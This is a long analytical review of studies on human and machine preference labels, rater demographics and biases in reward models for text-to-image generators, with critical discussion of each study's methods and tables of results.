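One experiment with VisionPrefer tested how harmlessness ratings affect the generated images. GPT-4 Vision had rated each image in the dataset separately for match to the prompt, beauty, fidelity and harmlessness, and the training label was the average of the four. The researchers trained a second reward model without the harmlessness ratings, used it to tune the generator, and then gave the generator prompts designed to produce unsafe images. An automatic detector flagged 20.2% of the results, compared with 4.4% when the training labels included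 harmlessness. The rates for generators tuned with HPS v2 and PickScore were 21.1% and 22.3%.

The images, the labeller and the other three ratings were the same in both versions, so the missing criterion probably caused this large difference. Dropping any of the other criteria had a much smaller effect. Without the beauty ratings, for example, the tuned model won 53.8% of comparisons on beauty, down from 56.0%.

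### Photographs in place of labelled pairs

The preferred image in a pair can still be a bad one. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows preferred images from Pick-a-Pic that have malformed details and unnatural colours. A generator trained on such a pair learns which image was less bad but gets no example of a good one. The researchers don't report how common these pairs are.

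One study tested whether photographs would work better as the preferred images. The photographs, taken from HPDv3 (the dataset behind HPSv3), had first appeared on photography websites. A program found each photograph's most eye-catching region, and an older generator repainted it, usually badly. The photograph was then used as the preferred image and its damaged copy as the rejected image, without anyone comparing them.

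Training had two stages. First, the generator learned to give photographs a higher probability than its own images, which brought its output closer to them. Then it was trained on the pairs with Diffusion-DPO. The first stage mattered because photographs look very different from the generator's usual output. The second stage alone raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's average PickScore from 20.65 to 20.74, while both stages together raised it to 21.04.

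The next table compares several versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts. DeQA is an automatic measure of technical image quality. The last two rows show results from applying the two-stage method to generated images, either from Pick-a-Pic or from the most popular images on Civitai, a website where people share AI-generated pictures.

| Training data | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA |
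|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| 851,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs, Diffusion-DPO | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| 512 photograph pairs, two stages | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Pick-a-Pic images, two stages | 21.26 | 0.67 | 7.85 | 3.68 |
| Civitai images, two stages | 21.57 | 0.74 | 8.67 | 4.01 |

By these measures, training on 512 photographs paired with damaged copies worked at least as well as training on 851,000 human choices. Human choices still had an indirect influence, because Chen, Deng and colleagues chose the 512 pairs whose photographs had the highest PickScore, a model of Pick-a-Pic users' taste. HPSv3, the measure that shows the clearest lead over Diffusion-DPO, was trained on a dataset that contains these photographs.

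With the same method, both sets of generated images in the last two rows led to higher scores than photographs did on all three reward models. Either people's favourite generated images are better training examples than photographs, or reward models trained mostly on generated images favour the look of such images. For Pick-a-Pic, technical quality fell slightly below the original model's on DeQA, which was not trained on preferences between generated images. This supports the second explanation. The Civitai images led to the highest DeQA score, so DeQA doesn't support that explanation for them.

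For the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Diffusion-DPO raised the preference scores but lowered DeQA from 4.09 to 3.96, while tuning on photographs raised both. In a study with 18 participants and 60 prompts, people preferred the version tuned on photographs to each of two alternatives. Participants did not compare versions tuned on photographs with versions tuned on Civitai images, so the study did not test the table's most surprising result.

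Chen, Deng and colleagues also found that raising a reward model's score made the generator's style more uniform. They had tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, the method that reduced variety in FLUX.1-dev. Further training on the photograph pairs made the light and colour more natural and the style less uniform. Their examples are persuasive, but the look of professional photographs is also a particular style. They had also removed photographs with muted colours, so the remaining ones would be a poor basis for learning how a fog scene should look.

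Alignment may not require comparisons between images, even when the images come from a preference dataset. Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, took only the winning images from Pick-a-Pic and had a language model write a slightly wrong prompt for each, such as one with "outside" instead of "inside". Stable Diffusion 1.5 then learned to denoise each image better with the right prompt than with the wrong one.

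This version beat the original generator on 75.8% of Pick-a-Pic's test prompts when scored by ImageReward, compared with 63.6% for Diffusion-DPO trained on the full pairs. On PickScore, it was slightly behind, at 70.6% against 71.6%. The method doesn't use the rejected images, but it still needs raters to choose the winners. In other experiments, Cheng Xian and colleagues used a million captioned images from the generator DALL·E 3 and no human choices, and the tuned model again scored above the original. They tested it only with automatic scores, so it is unknown whether people would notice the improvement.

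### Human and machine labels for the same images

None of these experiments changed only the person giving the labels. Pham and colleagues came closest, by replacing human labels with a machine's while keeping the images. They started from 5,000 pairs in FiFA, a filtered selection from Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2, and kept the human labels for a quarter. For the rest they used labels from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, which agreed with people on about 80% of a separate set of pairs. They note that the Diffusion-DPO paper had already proposed training on machine labels, from reward models and from general models such as CLIP.

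Simply mixing the two kinds of label treats the machine's mistakes as human choices. Pham and colleagues' method, DeDPO, uses the human-labelled quarter to estimate the effect of those mistakes and subtract it:

loss = M_all + (H_quarter − M_quarter).

M_all is the average Diffusion-DPO loss over all pairs with machine labels. H_quarter is the average loss over the human-labelled quarter with the human labels, and M_quarter is the average loss over the same quarter with machine labels. If the machine labels always match the human ones, the bracket is zero and training benefits from all 5,000 pairs. If they don't, M_all and M_quarter contain the same average error, which cancels out. This works only if the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of all the pairs. It also corrects towards the tastes of those particular raters, whatever they are.

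The table gives the average PickScore of images from two generators after training on the FiFA pairs.

| Labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding the machine-labeled pairs gave slightly worse results than leaving them out. With the correction, both generators matched the results of training on human labels alone. When Pham and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs from HPD v2, the choice of labels hardly mattered, and the average PickScore varied by no more than 0.08 for either generator.

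Differences of this size should be interpreted with caution. Pham and colleagues also tried labels from CLIP, which agreed with people only about half the time, little better than chance. Mixing these labels in directly clearly did harm, lowering Stable Diffusion 1.5's score to 21.46. Yet with DeDPO the score was 21.90, above the 21.76 from the same human labels alone. The CLIP labels probably did not cause that gain, since they contain almost no information about people's choices. It may come from a side effect of the new loss or from chance, and so may part of the gain with Qwen's labels.

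Pham and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare images from the two SDXL models, one trained on 5,000 human labels and the other with DeDPO. The models' average PickScore and HPS v2 scores were nearly identical. But on 200 prompts, Gemini preferred the DeDPO model's image about 57% of the time and the other model's about 30%, and rated the rest as ties. An AI judge can detect differences that average scores miss, but it can also have biases of its own. Pham and colleagues did not have people compare the images to check which explains this result.

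## Do people outside the rater pool want the same images?

People who differ in sex, ethnic background or country judge some generated images differently, but the best direct evidence concerns harm rather than taste. One viewer may find an image for the prompt "beautiful secretary" attractive and true to offices in their country but still object to the stereotype, while another may find it harmless but ugly. Preference datasets mostly record how good images look and how well they match their prompts, so a disagreement about harm or cultural accuracy doesn't show that two groups would choose different images from an ordinary preference pair.

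### Judgements of harm

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) compared how different demographic groups judged the same images. Its dataset, DIVE, has 30 groups of raters, one for each combination of two sexes, three age bands and five ethnic categories. The team recruited 23 to 25 people per group through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 637 raters remained after checks for careless answers.

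The equal group sizes make comparisons easier, but the raters don't represent the population of the world, or even of one country. All of them lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, spoke fluent English, had at least a technical or community college education, and had agreed to see harmful content. Some ethnic categories were also very broad. "East Asian" included people from the Middle East, and "South Asian" included people from Southeast Asia.

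The 1,000 images and their prompts came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to find innocent-sounding prompts that led generators to make harmful images. Of the images, 450 raised concerns about bias, 300 about sexual content and 250 about violence. Rastogi and colleagues favoured images that the submitter and five raters trained in safety policy had disagreed about, so people probably disagree more about the images in DIVE than about ordinary generated images.

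Each rater judged about 50 images, which gave about 32 ratings per image. They scored each image from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), first for themselves and then for other people. The table gives the average scores.

| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
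| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Aged 18 to 27 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Aged 28 to 43 | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Aged 44 or over | 0.96 | 1.27 |

Women reported more harm to themselves than men did, and Black raters reported more than White raters did. Age made almost no difference. The groups' scores overlap heavily, however. After adjusting for the image's topic and the raters' other characteristics, a randomly chosen woman has a 55% chance of giving a higher score than a randomly chosen man, where 50% would mean no difference. A Black rater has a 57% chance of giving a higher score than a White rater, the largest difference between any two ethnic groups.

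The quality checks may have affected these averages. Rastogi and colleagues inspected the work of anyone who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times, because someone could do this and pass the attention checks without looking at the images. They read the person's other answers before discarding any work, but careful raters who found little to object to were still more likely to be inspected than those who objected often.

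### Agreement within a group

Average scores don't show whether the members of a group object to the same images. To measure this, Rastogi and colleagues used the group association index:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else.

Both parts of the index correct for chance, as Cohen's kappa does. An index above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. Each of the 30 groups gave only about one rating per image, so the researchers calculated the index for larger groups defined by one or two characteristics. They used the higher of each rater's two harm scores.

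| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Women | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| White women | 0.29 | 0.26 | 1.14 |
| Black raters | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Black raters aged 28 to 43 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
| Black raters aged 18 to 27 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| Latinx raters aged 44 or over | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.83 |

Only the three results for Black raters remained statistically significant after correction for the number of groups tested. Younger Black raters seem to share a view of these images that a mixed pool would partly hide, but their agreement with each other is only 0.33. Age and ethnicity therefore leave most of the variation in answers unexplained, and a single young Black rater would represent the rest poorly.

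Rastogi and colleagues also simulated a developer who has only a few ratings per image. They drew five responses from one group and five from everyone else, called an image unsafe if its average score exceeded a threshold, and repeated this 100 times. In at least half the draws, Black, Latinx and South Asian raters, as separate groups, each flagged 24 to 28 images for bias that the other raters did not, or about 6% of the 450 bias images. In each of the three categories, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men did not.

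The 100 repetitions make these counts look more certain than they are. Each image had only about six raters from each ethnic group, so repeated draws of five mostly reuse the same people. The researchers also don't give the count for randomly formed groups, which would show how many such splits happen by chance.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

The differences shrank when raters judged harm to others. The probability of a woman giving a higher score than a man fell from 55% to 52%, and the probability of a Black rater giving a higher score than a White rater fell from 57% to 53%. Rastogi and colleagues did not test why, but the wording of the questions may explain it. The first is about the rater's own reaction, which depends on their experience. The second is about how harmful "any other people" would find the image, so all raters estimate the same thing. A man who isn't bothered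 by a sexualised image of a secretary can still expect many people to be. The word "any" may also lead raters to imagine whoever would be most offended, which would help explain why every group gave higher scores for others.

Another possibility is that people guess more when they answer for strangers. Guessing alone would pull the probabilities towards 50% but leave the gap between the groups' average scores about the same. That gap also narrowed, from 0.23 to 0.09 between women and men and from 0.43 to 0.20 between Black and White raters, so guessing can't be the whole explanation.

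If raters are estimating the same thing, they should also agree more about harm to others than about harm to themselves. The figures for agreement within groups can't test this because they use only the higher of each rater's two scores.

Raters may not have kept the two questions apart. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) examined written comments from an earlier version of this study. Its average scores are identical to DIVE's, so it doesn't independently confirm them. White women in particular often explained their ratings by how an image might affect other people. One worried that an image of a poor household might offend Argentinians. The researchers suggest that this habit could partly explain women's higher scores. Their evidence is thin, because only 8.4% of ratings came with a comment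 and they relied on a language model to summarise the comments.

The question a developer asks raters can therefore change how much the choice of raters matters. A safety team that asks about harm to others will find smaller differences between groups, but it will learn less about which people the images upset.

### Trained safety raters and AI judges

The earlier study also compared these raters with the five who had training in safety policy. For about 25% of the images, most of the trained raters called the image safe but the wider pool called it unsafe. The disagreement was greatest for bias. Rastogi and colleagues contrast this with an earlier dataset of text conversations, in which the trained raters were stricter. They suggest that images are more open to interpretation than text.

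The choice of images could also produce this result. Images that all five trained raters had called unsafe made up 44% of the original contest data but only 5.5% of the selection, while images that none of the five had called unsafe made up 37% of the selection. Other people therefore had many chances to be stricter than the trained raters and few to be more lenient. Using the higher of each person's two scores also made the wider pool look stricter. Because nobody recorded the trained raters' age, sex or ethnicity, the study can't separate the effect of their training from the effect of their background.

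For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues tested whether an AI judge could predict each group's ratings. They used Gemma, a small vision-language model, and compared its scores with people's using Kendall's tau. When they prompted Gemma to take the perspective of a group member, such as an East Asian woman aged 44 or over, the average tau was 0.23. Without that instruction, it was 0.02.

Of the published prompts, only the one with a perspective explained that 0 means safe and 4 means very unsafe. Much of the gain may come from that explanation rather than from anything Gemma had learned about how groups differ. A fairer test would explain the scale in both prompts and check whether the scores for one group's perspective match that group's ratings better than they match other groups' ratings.

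### Cultural accuracy in ten countries

An image can be harmless and still misrepresent a custom. *CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) contains 983 prompts about family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. GPT-4o wrote the prompts from an educational guide to national customs, and the researchers kept those that at least two of three local people recognised as realistic. Four generators, including FLUX.1-dev and GPT-Image, then produced 3,637 images from these prompts.

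The 390 raters also came from Prolific, with between 25 and 83 for each country. They were nationals of the country, had been born there and had spent most of their childhood there. They also still lived there, though the researchers relaxed this last condition for China. Three people judged each image.

Raters scored each image 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it matched both the words of the prompt and what a local person would expect to see. An image of a Hindu wedding, for example, should include the sacred fire even if the prompt doesn't mention it. The score was below 1 in 44% of ratings. Raters attributed about half of these lower scores only to a mismatch with something the prompt stated, nearly a third only to a mismatch with an unstated expectation, and most of the rest to both.

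In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two thirds of the comments concerned something stated in the prompt. Raters in Japan and Iran complained mainly about unmet expectations that weren't in the prompt, such as missing rituals or the wrong clothes. Asian raters tended to give lower scores. But raters judged only images for their own country's prompts, so these results can't show whether Japanese raters are stricter than German ones or whether generators depict Japan less accurately. To find out, people from both countries would have to judge the same images.

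Comparisons within a country avoid this problem, and Nayak and colleagues made two. For 2,248 images rated by both men and women, men gave an average score of 0.74 and women gave 0.72. This difference of 0.02 is very small, since splitting the ratings at random gave a gap of 0.01. Giving each country equal weight reduces the difference to less than 0.01.

Some countries had much larger gaps between women's and men's scores, but in opposite directions. Women gave higher scores than men in Chile (0.80 vs. 0.68) and lower scores in China (0.60 vs. 0.70). Only about 22% of the Chilean raters, or roughly eight people, were women, so one or two who gave high scores could account for much of the gap.

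Age seemed to matter more. The average rating was 0.75 among raters aged 18 to 24, 0.74 among those aged 25 to 44, and 0.68 among those aged 45 or over. Nayak and colleagues suggest that older people may be more attached to traditional customs. But in Chile the oldest group's average was 0.45, against 0.77 for the youngest, and leaving Chile out nearly halves the overall gap. The average age of the Chilean raters was 31, so the oldest group there was probably very small. The researchers also required ratings from only two of the three age groups for each image, so the youngest and oldest raters did not always judge the same images.

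These patterns differ from those in DIVE, where women consistently reported more harm than men and age made almost no difference. The two studies had different raters and images, but the contrast suggests that a group strict about harm is not necessarily strict about cultural accuracy.

People of the same nationality also disagreed. Their agreement on how well an image matched its prompt, corrected for chance, was 0.32. Some of the disagreement arose because raters penalized the same fault more or less severely. For example, two Chinese raters both noticed that an image of a festival showed the wrong kind of porridge, but one gave it 0 and the other gave it 0.5.

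### Automatic scores and local judgements

Nayak and colleagues then used Spearman's correlation to test whether automatic scores matched the local ratings. UnifiedReward is a vision-language model trained on human preferences, and VIEScore uses GPT-4o as an AI judge. The table also gives the correlation between people's ratings.

| Who or what gave the score | Match to the prompt | Overall score |
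|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| VIEScore | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| The model behind UnifiedReward, before preference training | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The two best automatic scores come fairly close to agreeing with people as much as people agree with each other, partly because people agree so little. They do worse on explanations. Four language models compared VIEScore's reasons with the raters' and gave an average mark of 2.19 out of 5. Giving GPT-4o the instructions written for human raters raised its correlation with raters on how well images match the prompt only from 0.30 to 0.32.

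Preference training nearly doubled UnifiedReward's correlation with local judgements of how well images match the prompt, even though the training data did not specifically target cultural scenes. General preferences therefore contain some information that transfers to cultural accuracy, perhaps because training a model to detect missing objects also helps it detect missing cultural details, such as a sacred fire.

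HPS v2, the reward model trained on choices by 57 contractors, scored relatively low overall. Nayak and colleagues think this is probably because its raters and prompts lacked variety. Its older architecture and its training on images from older generators could also have lowered its score. Training a reward model of the same design on the same images, but with choices from a more varied rater pool, would help separate these explanations.

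In Nayak and colleagues' study, raters' overall scores correlated more strongly with how well the image matched the prompt (0.68) than with image quality (0.45). They point out that quality often dominates in side-by-side comparisons, such as those in Pick-a-Pic. The difference may come from the task rather than the people, since the study's raters had to look for mismatches and explain them before giving an overall score.

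### One rater for a whole community

A developer can ask a community to choose someone to judge on its behalf, instead of asking many individuals. For *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), researchers from Microsoft, Canva and two American universities worked with three disability organisations, one each for blind and partially sighted people in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and people with dwarfism in the United States. Each organisation assembled 400 photographs, with descriptions, showing how its members wanted to appear.

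The researchers drew 100 prompts from each collection and planned 300 images per community, with one image from each of three generators for each prompt. One designated leader in each organisation rated the images from 1 to 5 for how well they represented the community. One community supplied only some of its ratings, and the researchers describe the resulting model as unreliable.

They then trained a separate scoring model for each community, starting from Phi-4, a vision-language model. To test the models, they wrote 40 new prompts per community, such as "A blind person cooking", and the same leaders rated 90 to 120 new images. The table gives Kendall's tau between each automatic score and the leader's ratings.

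| Score | Blind and partially sighted, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPS v2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| CAIRE, a measure of cultural relevance | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LLaVAScore, a measure of match to the prompt | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 without community training | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community-trained model | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

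If ties are ignored, a tau of 0.02 means that HPS v2 put 51% of image pairs in the same order as the leader, barely better than chance. The figures for the community-trained models were 61%, 68% and 75%, all clearly better than the untrained Phi-4. These models also filtered out more of the images that the leaders had rated poorly (1 or 2). The untrained model let through 95% to 100% of these, while the community-trained models let through 20% to 50% and kept 69% to 90% of the good ones.

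The lead over the best existing score is less certain. Against LLaVAScore, the probabilities of such a lead arising by chance were 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03. With three tests, a probability must be below 0.017 to count as significant, and none was. For blind and partially sighted people, CAIRE was the best existing score, so the lead there was only 0.05. All three results still favour the community-trained models, and if the tests were independent, combining them by a standard method would give a probability of about 0.02. There is therefore some evidence of an advantage overall, but not in any one community.

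A model could score well partly by recognising images from the weakest generator, because the researchers deliberately chose three generators of different quality and used the same three for training and testing. Measuring tau separately for each generator would show how much this matters.

The contractors who labelled HPS v2's training data chose attractive images that matched a prompt, while disabled community leaders in Kenya judged whether an image represented their community well. An image of a blind woman in a blindfold could be beautifully lit and still deserve the leaders' lowest rating. Because the two groups judged different things, HPS v2's low scores don't show that their tastes differ.

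### Can one person speak for a community?

The researchers argue that a community decides together how it should be represented, so the right judge is someone it has authorised who has consulted its members. The Kenyan organisation for blind and partially sighted people represents more than 3,000 learners. Its leader held a workshop with 16 people and consulted more than 50 over three months. By the end, the leader could state clear priorities that fifty strangers recruited online might never have discussed, such as showing learners with their hands on a device and sitting alongside sighted classmates.

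This is a good argument for letting the leader set the standard, but it is weaker evidence that the leader's ratings of individual images match the ratings members would give. Members helped choose photographs of real people, but they did not discuss how much to mark down a generated image with a good classroom scene and a badly drawn braille machine. The leader had to make many such trade-offs alone.

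In the only reliability check, the same leader rated some of the images again six months later. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.54 on quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The researchers attribute the changes to growing skill, because the leader often lowered a rating after noticing another fault. If so, the model learned from the leader's less careful first ratings. The check also did not test whether other members agreed with either set of ratings.

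In each of the three communities, only the leader rated the images, including the test images, so we can't tell whether the results reflect the community's shared standard or the leader's own taste. A better test would have 20 other members rate the test images independently. If the leader's ratings predicted the members' average better than a typical member's ratings did, the case for relying on one authorised person would be much stronger.

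The researchers also did not test one community's model on another's ratings. The two dwarfism organisations are an obvious pair to compare, because their leaders judged images for the same 40 prompts. If the American model predicted the Kenyan leader's ratings as well as the Kenyan model did, much of what both had learned would be about dwarfism or image quality in general rather than what a particular community wants.

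### A worldwide vote on taste

Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen asked people in 145 countries about their taste in images. But for each question they published only one ranking of the four generators, which combined everyone's answers, so the rankings can't show whether people in different countries wanted the same images.

They could probably answer this for whole generators without collecting new votes, because the system recorded each participant's location. They collected about 700,000 votes on each question, spread over six pairings of generators. A continent that supplied a tenth of the votes would have about 11,700 for each pairing, enough to estimate a win rate to within about one percentage point. Comparing preferences for individual images would be harder, because each pair received only 26 votes, and that continent would have supplied two or three of them.

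Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen suggest that their shortage of North American raters matters less because North America is culturally close to Europe. Separate rankings for the two continents would show whether their tastes in images are similar.

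## Do reward models favour some depicted people over others, and are the raters the cause?

Several reward models give higher scores to images of some people than to similar images of others. Optimising images for higher scores can also change a depicted person's clothing, apparent race or apparent sex. Possible causes include the raters' taste, their instructions, the prompts, the images they compared, and what the reward model learned before preference training.

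Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, looked for such effects in two ways. First, they optimised the starting noise of three fast generators (SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α) to raise the score from one reward model at a time. Then they compared the scores of images that showed people of different races or sexes in nearly the same scene.

### Sexualised images

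In the first experiment, the prompts were for a full-body photo of a male or female person, sometimes with a stated race and an activity such as eating a pizza. A classifier rated the sexual content of each image as neutral, low, medium or high, before and after optimisation, and the researchers counted everything above neutral as "not safe for work".

Optimising for PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of images the classifier flagged by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The paper gives these increases as percentages, but they are differences between two shares.

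Abdel Magid and colleagues don't report how often the classifier is wrong about images like these. Suppose it flags a share s of the sexualised images and a share f of the others. Then

measured change = (s − f) × true change.

If the true increase were the same for both sexes, s − f would have to be 2.7 times as large for women as for men, for example 0.95 against 0.35. The classifier would then have to miss most sexualised images of men, which seems unlikely but possible.

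A second measure supports the finding. A separate program calculated how much of the visible person, excluding the face, was bare skin, and PickScore increased this 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Bare skin isn't always sexual, but the two measures together are good evidence that PickScore affects images of women more, though the exact ratio is less certain.

### From Black to White

Other prompts, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", named an occupation but no race or sex. The researchers searched for starting noise that produced an image of a person of a particular race and sex, then optimised that noise for a higher score. The search worked better for some groups than others, and produced 1,114 images of White people, 461 of Black people, 147 of Asian people and 78 of Latino people.

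They also ran the optimisation in reverse to lower the score. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures and covers all 1,800 images. At the start, 62% of these images showed White people.

| Score | Black to White when raising the score | Black to White when lowering it | All images classified as White after raising it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 86.1% | 23.6% | 95% |
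| ImageReward | 80.5% | 21.3% | 90% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 8.2% | 67% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 20.6% | 54% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 5.7% | 31.2% | 44% |
| Incompression | 10.4% | 7.8% | 61% |

Incompression is a control that measures fine detail in an image and is not trained on any data. With it, 10.4% of images changed category, which gives a rough estimate of how many change because of classification errors or because any optimisation disturbs them.

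Whether the generator is pushed to raise or lower the score matters a great deal, since lowering the HPS v2 score turned only 23.6% of Black images White. This result is evidence against another possible explanation, which is that a strong push in any direction might return the generator from starting images found by a special search to its usual output, which may be mostly White.

The race classifier could also have mislabelled some images. It used CLIP to compare each image with portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had reported their own race and sex. Abdel Magid and colleagues don't report its error rate on generated images of people at work. Its results for Latino people look especially unreliable, since a third of their images became White even with the control.

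Such errors probably don't explain the results for Black people. HPS v2 is based on CLIP, so optimising for it might exploit the classifier's mistakes, but ImageReward had nearly the same effect and is based on a different model, BLIP.

The biases also differ between reward models. PickScore sexualised images the most but reduced the share of White people. ImageReward turned 39% of depicted women into men, compared with 11% for PickScore.

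The results from the matched images were consistent with those from the optimisation. HPS v2 and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even for negative prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". For occupation prompts, images of men tended to score higher than images of women for jobs held mostly by men in the United States, and lower for jobs held mostly by women. The matched images sometimes also differed in earrings, facial hair or background, so race and sex may not explain all of the difference in scores.

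### Changing only the lightness of skin

In an August 2026 audit, *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (not the Xu of ImageReward) changed only the lightness of the skin in 210 real photographs of faces and 54 images from SDXL. Each change made the skin lighter or darker by at most 15 units on a 100-unit scale. Four models then scored the original and altered versions with the neutral prompt "a photo".

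LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore scored images of real faces highest when the skin was at or near its original lightness, and lower the more it was lightened or darkened. Xu interprets this as a preference for unaltered images rather than for any particular skin colour.

To test this interpretation, Xu applied the same lightness shift to everything except the skin. This placebo lowered LAION-Aesthetics scores 0.81 times as much as changing the skin did, and PickScore scores 1.22 times as much. Both ratios are statistically consistent with 1, so the penalty doesn't depend on skin. However, PickScore gave strongly blurred photographs higher scores than the originals, so the penalty doesn't come from a general preference for unaltered images either.

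LAION-Aesthetics scored darkened versions of SDXL's faces higher than lightened ones, but did the reverse for real faces. Xu's asymmetry measure, which is negative when the darkened versions score higher, was −0.211 for SDXL's faces and +0.032 for real ones. When a program used LAION-Aesthetics to pick the best of four versions, the skin it chose for SDXL's faces was 26 degrees darker on a scale used in dermatology, or about one step on a six-step scale of skin types. Real faces showed no detectable change.

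Xu attributes the preference on synthetic faces to the way SDXL renders different skin tones. This is unproven, because each image was compared with an altered copy of itself. SDXL's faces might have been too bright, so that darkening improved them. Whatever the cause, the reversal shows that the results of an audit using only generated faces can be wrong for photographs.

Xu also calls HPS v2's response to skin lightness negligible because its score changed so little. But HPS v2 and LAION-Aesthetics use different scales, so the sizes of their changes aren't comparable. Even a small difference in score can decide which image a program keeps, and using HPS v2 to select the highest-scoring of four versions of a real face made the skin 4.3 degrees lighter.

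These results neither confirm nor refute those of Abdel Magid and colleagues, as Xu acknowledges. People judge race from facial shape and hair as well as skin, and Xu changed only the skin. A reward model could give the same score after small changes in skin lightness and still score White people's faces higher. Xu also scored existing images, whereas the noise optimisation took 100 steps and could change the whole person.

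### Who rated the images behind LAION-Aesthetics?

LAION-Aesthetics predicts how much people will like an image, without using the prompt. LAION, a non-profit organisation, used it to filter images from the web, and Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on the filtered images. The predictor's biases could therefore affect a generator before any preference tuning.

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) compared the captions of images above and below a score of 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. Captions mentioning women were over-represented among the high-scoring images, and those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were under-represented. In the high-scoring set, 15,706 captions contained "woman" or "women", 102 contained "gay" or "gays", and none contained "non-binary".

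These counts show what the filter kept, but not whether it favoured women as such. Captions that mention women might more often belong to posed portraits by professional photographers, which could score well for other reasons.

The researchers also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the departments of African, Islamic or Egyptian art. A preference for flat, realistic pictures fits the data better than the preference for western and Japanese art that Taylor and colleagues see. None of the 30,011 Greek and Roman images reached 6.5 either, and only one of the 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts did.

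Results for paintings fit this too. In a collection of mostly western art, 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted realistic street scenes, scored at least 6.5. Only one of Picasso's 762 works and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the score is better described as a measure of photorealism.

They then traced the predictor's training data through public documents and a video by LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann.

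| Source of ratings | Images | Who gave the ratings | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | Members of an English-language photography contest site | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 volunteers | 1.5 |

The 50 most active people gave 87.4% of the ratings in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, so its effective number of raters, by the measure introduced earlier, is at most about 65. Schuhmann chose the model's design by looking at its results, and used his own taste to decide how to combine the datasets.

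This history makes it plausible that photographers' tastes produced the preference for realism, but there are other explanations. About 60% of the training images came from a photography site, so the model had far more examples of good photographs than of good abstract art. Contest members also rated photographs against a theme, and themes such as fear tended to get lower ratings. Once the ratings were separated from their themes, a frightening image could seem bad even if the members had admired it.

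### Images that are meant to be unattractive

A single standard of beauty also causes a problem when the user wants an ugly image. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that reward models penalise unattractive images even when the prompt asks for them. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add requests for features people usually dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or distressing emotions. Generators then made one image from each version of the prompt.

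Each reward model scored both images against the prompt for the unattractive one. An AI judge, whose judgements agreed well with people's, had picked the image that better matched that prompt.

| Model | Starting point | Chose the image that matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | no preference training | 96.5% |
| CLIP | no preference training | 91.3% |
| PickScore | CLIP | 85.1% |
| HPS | CLIP | 83.5% |
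| ImageReward | BLIP | 76.2% |
| MPS | CLIP | 70.6% |
| HPS v2.1 | CLIP | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP could usually identify the right image, so the reward models' lower accuracy probably comes from preference training. But the unattractive image was almost always the correct answer, so a model that favoured unattractive images regardless of the prompt would have done very well. The test therefore measures bias against such images more than the ability to match images to prompts.

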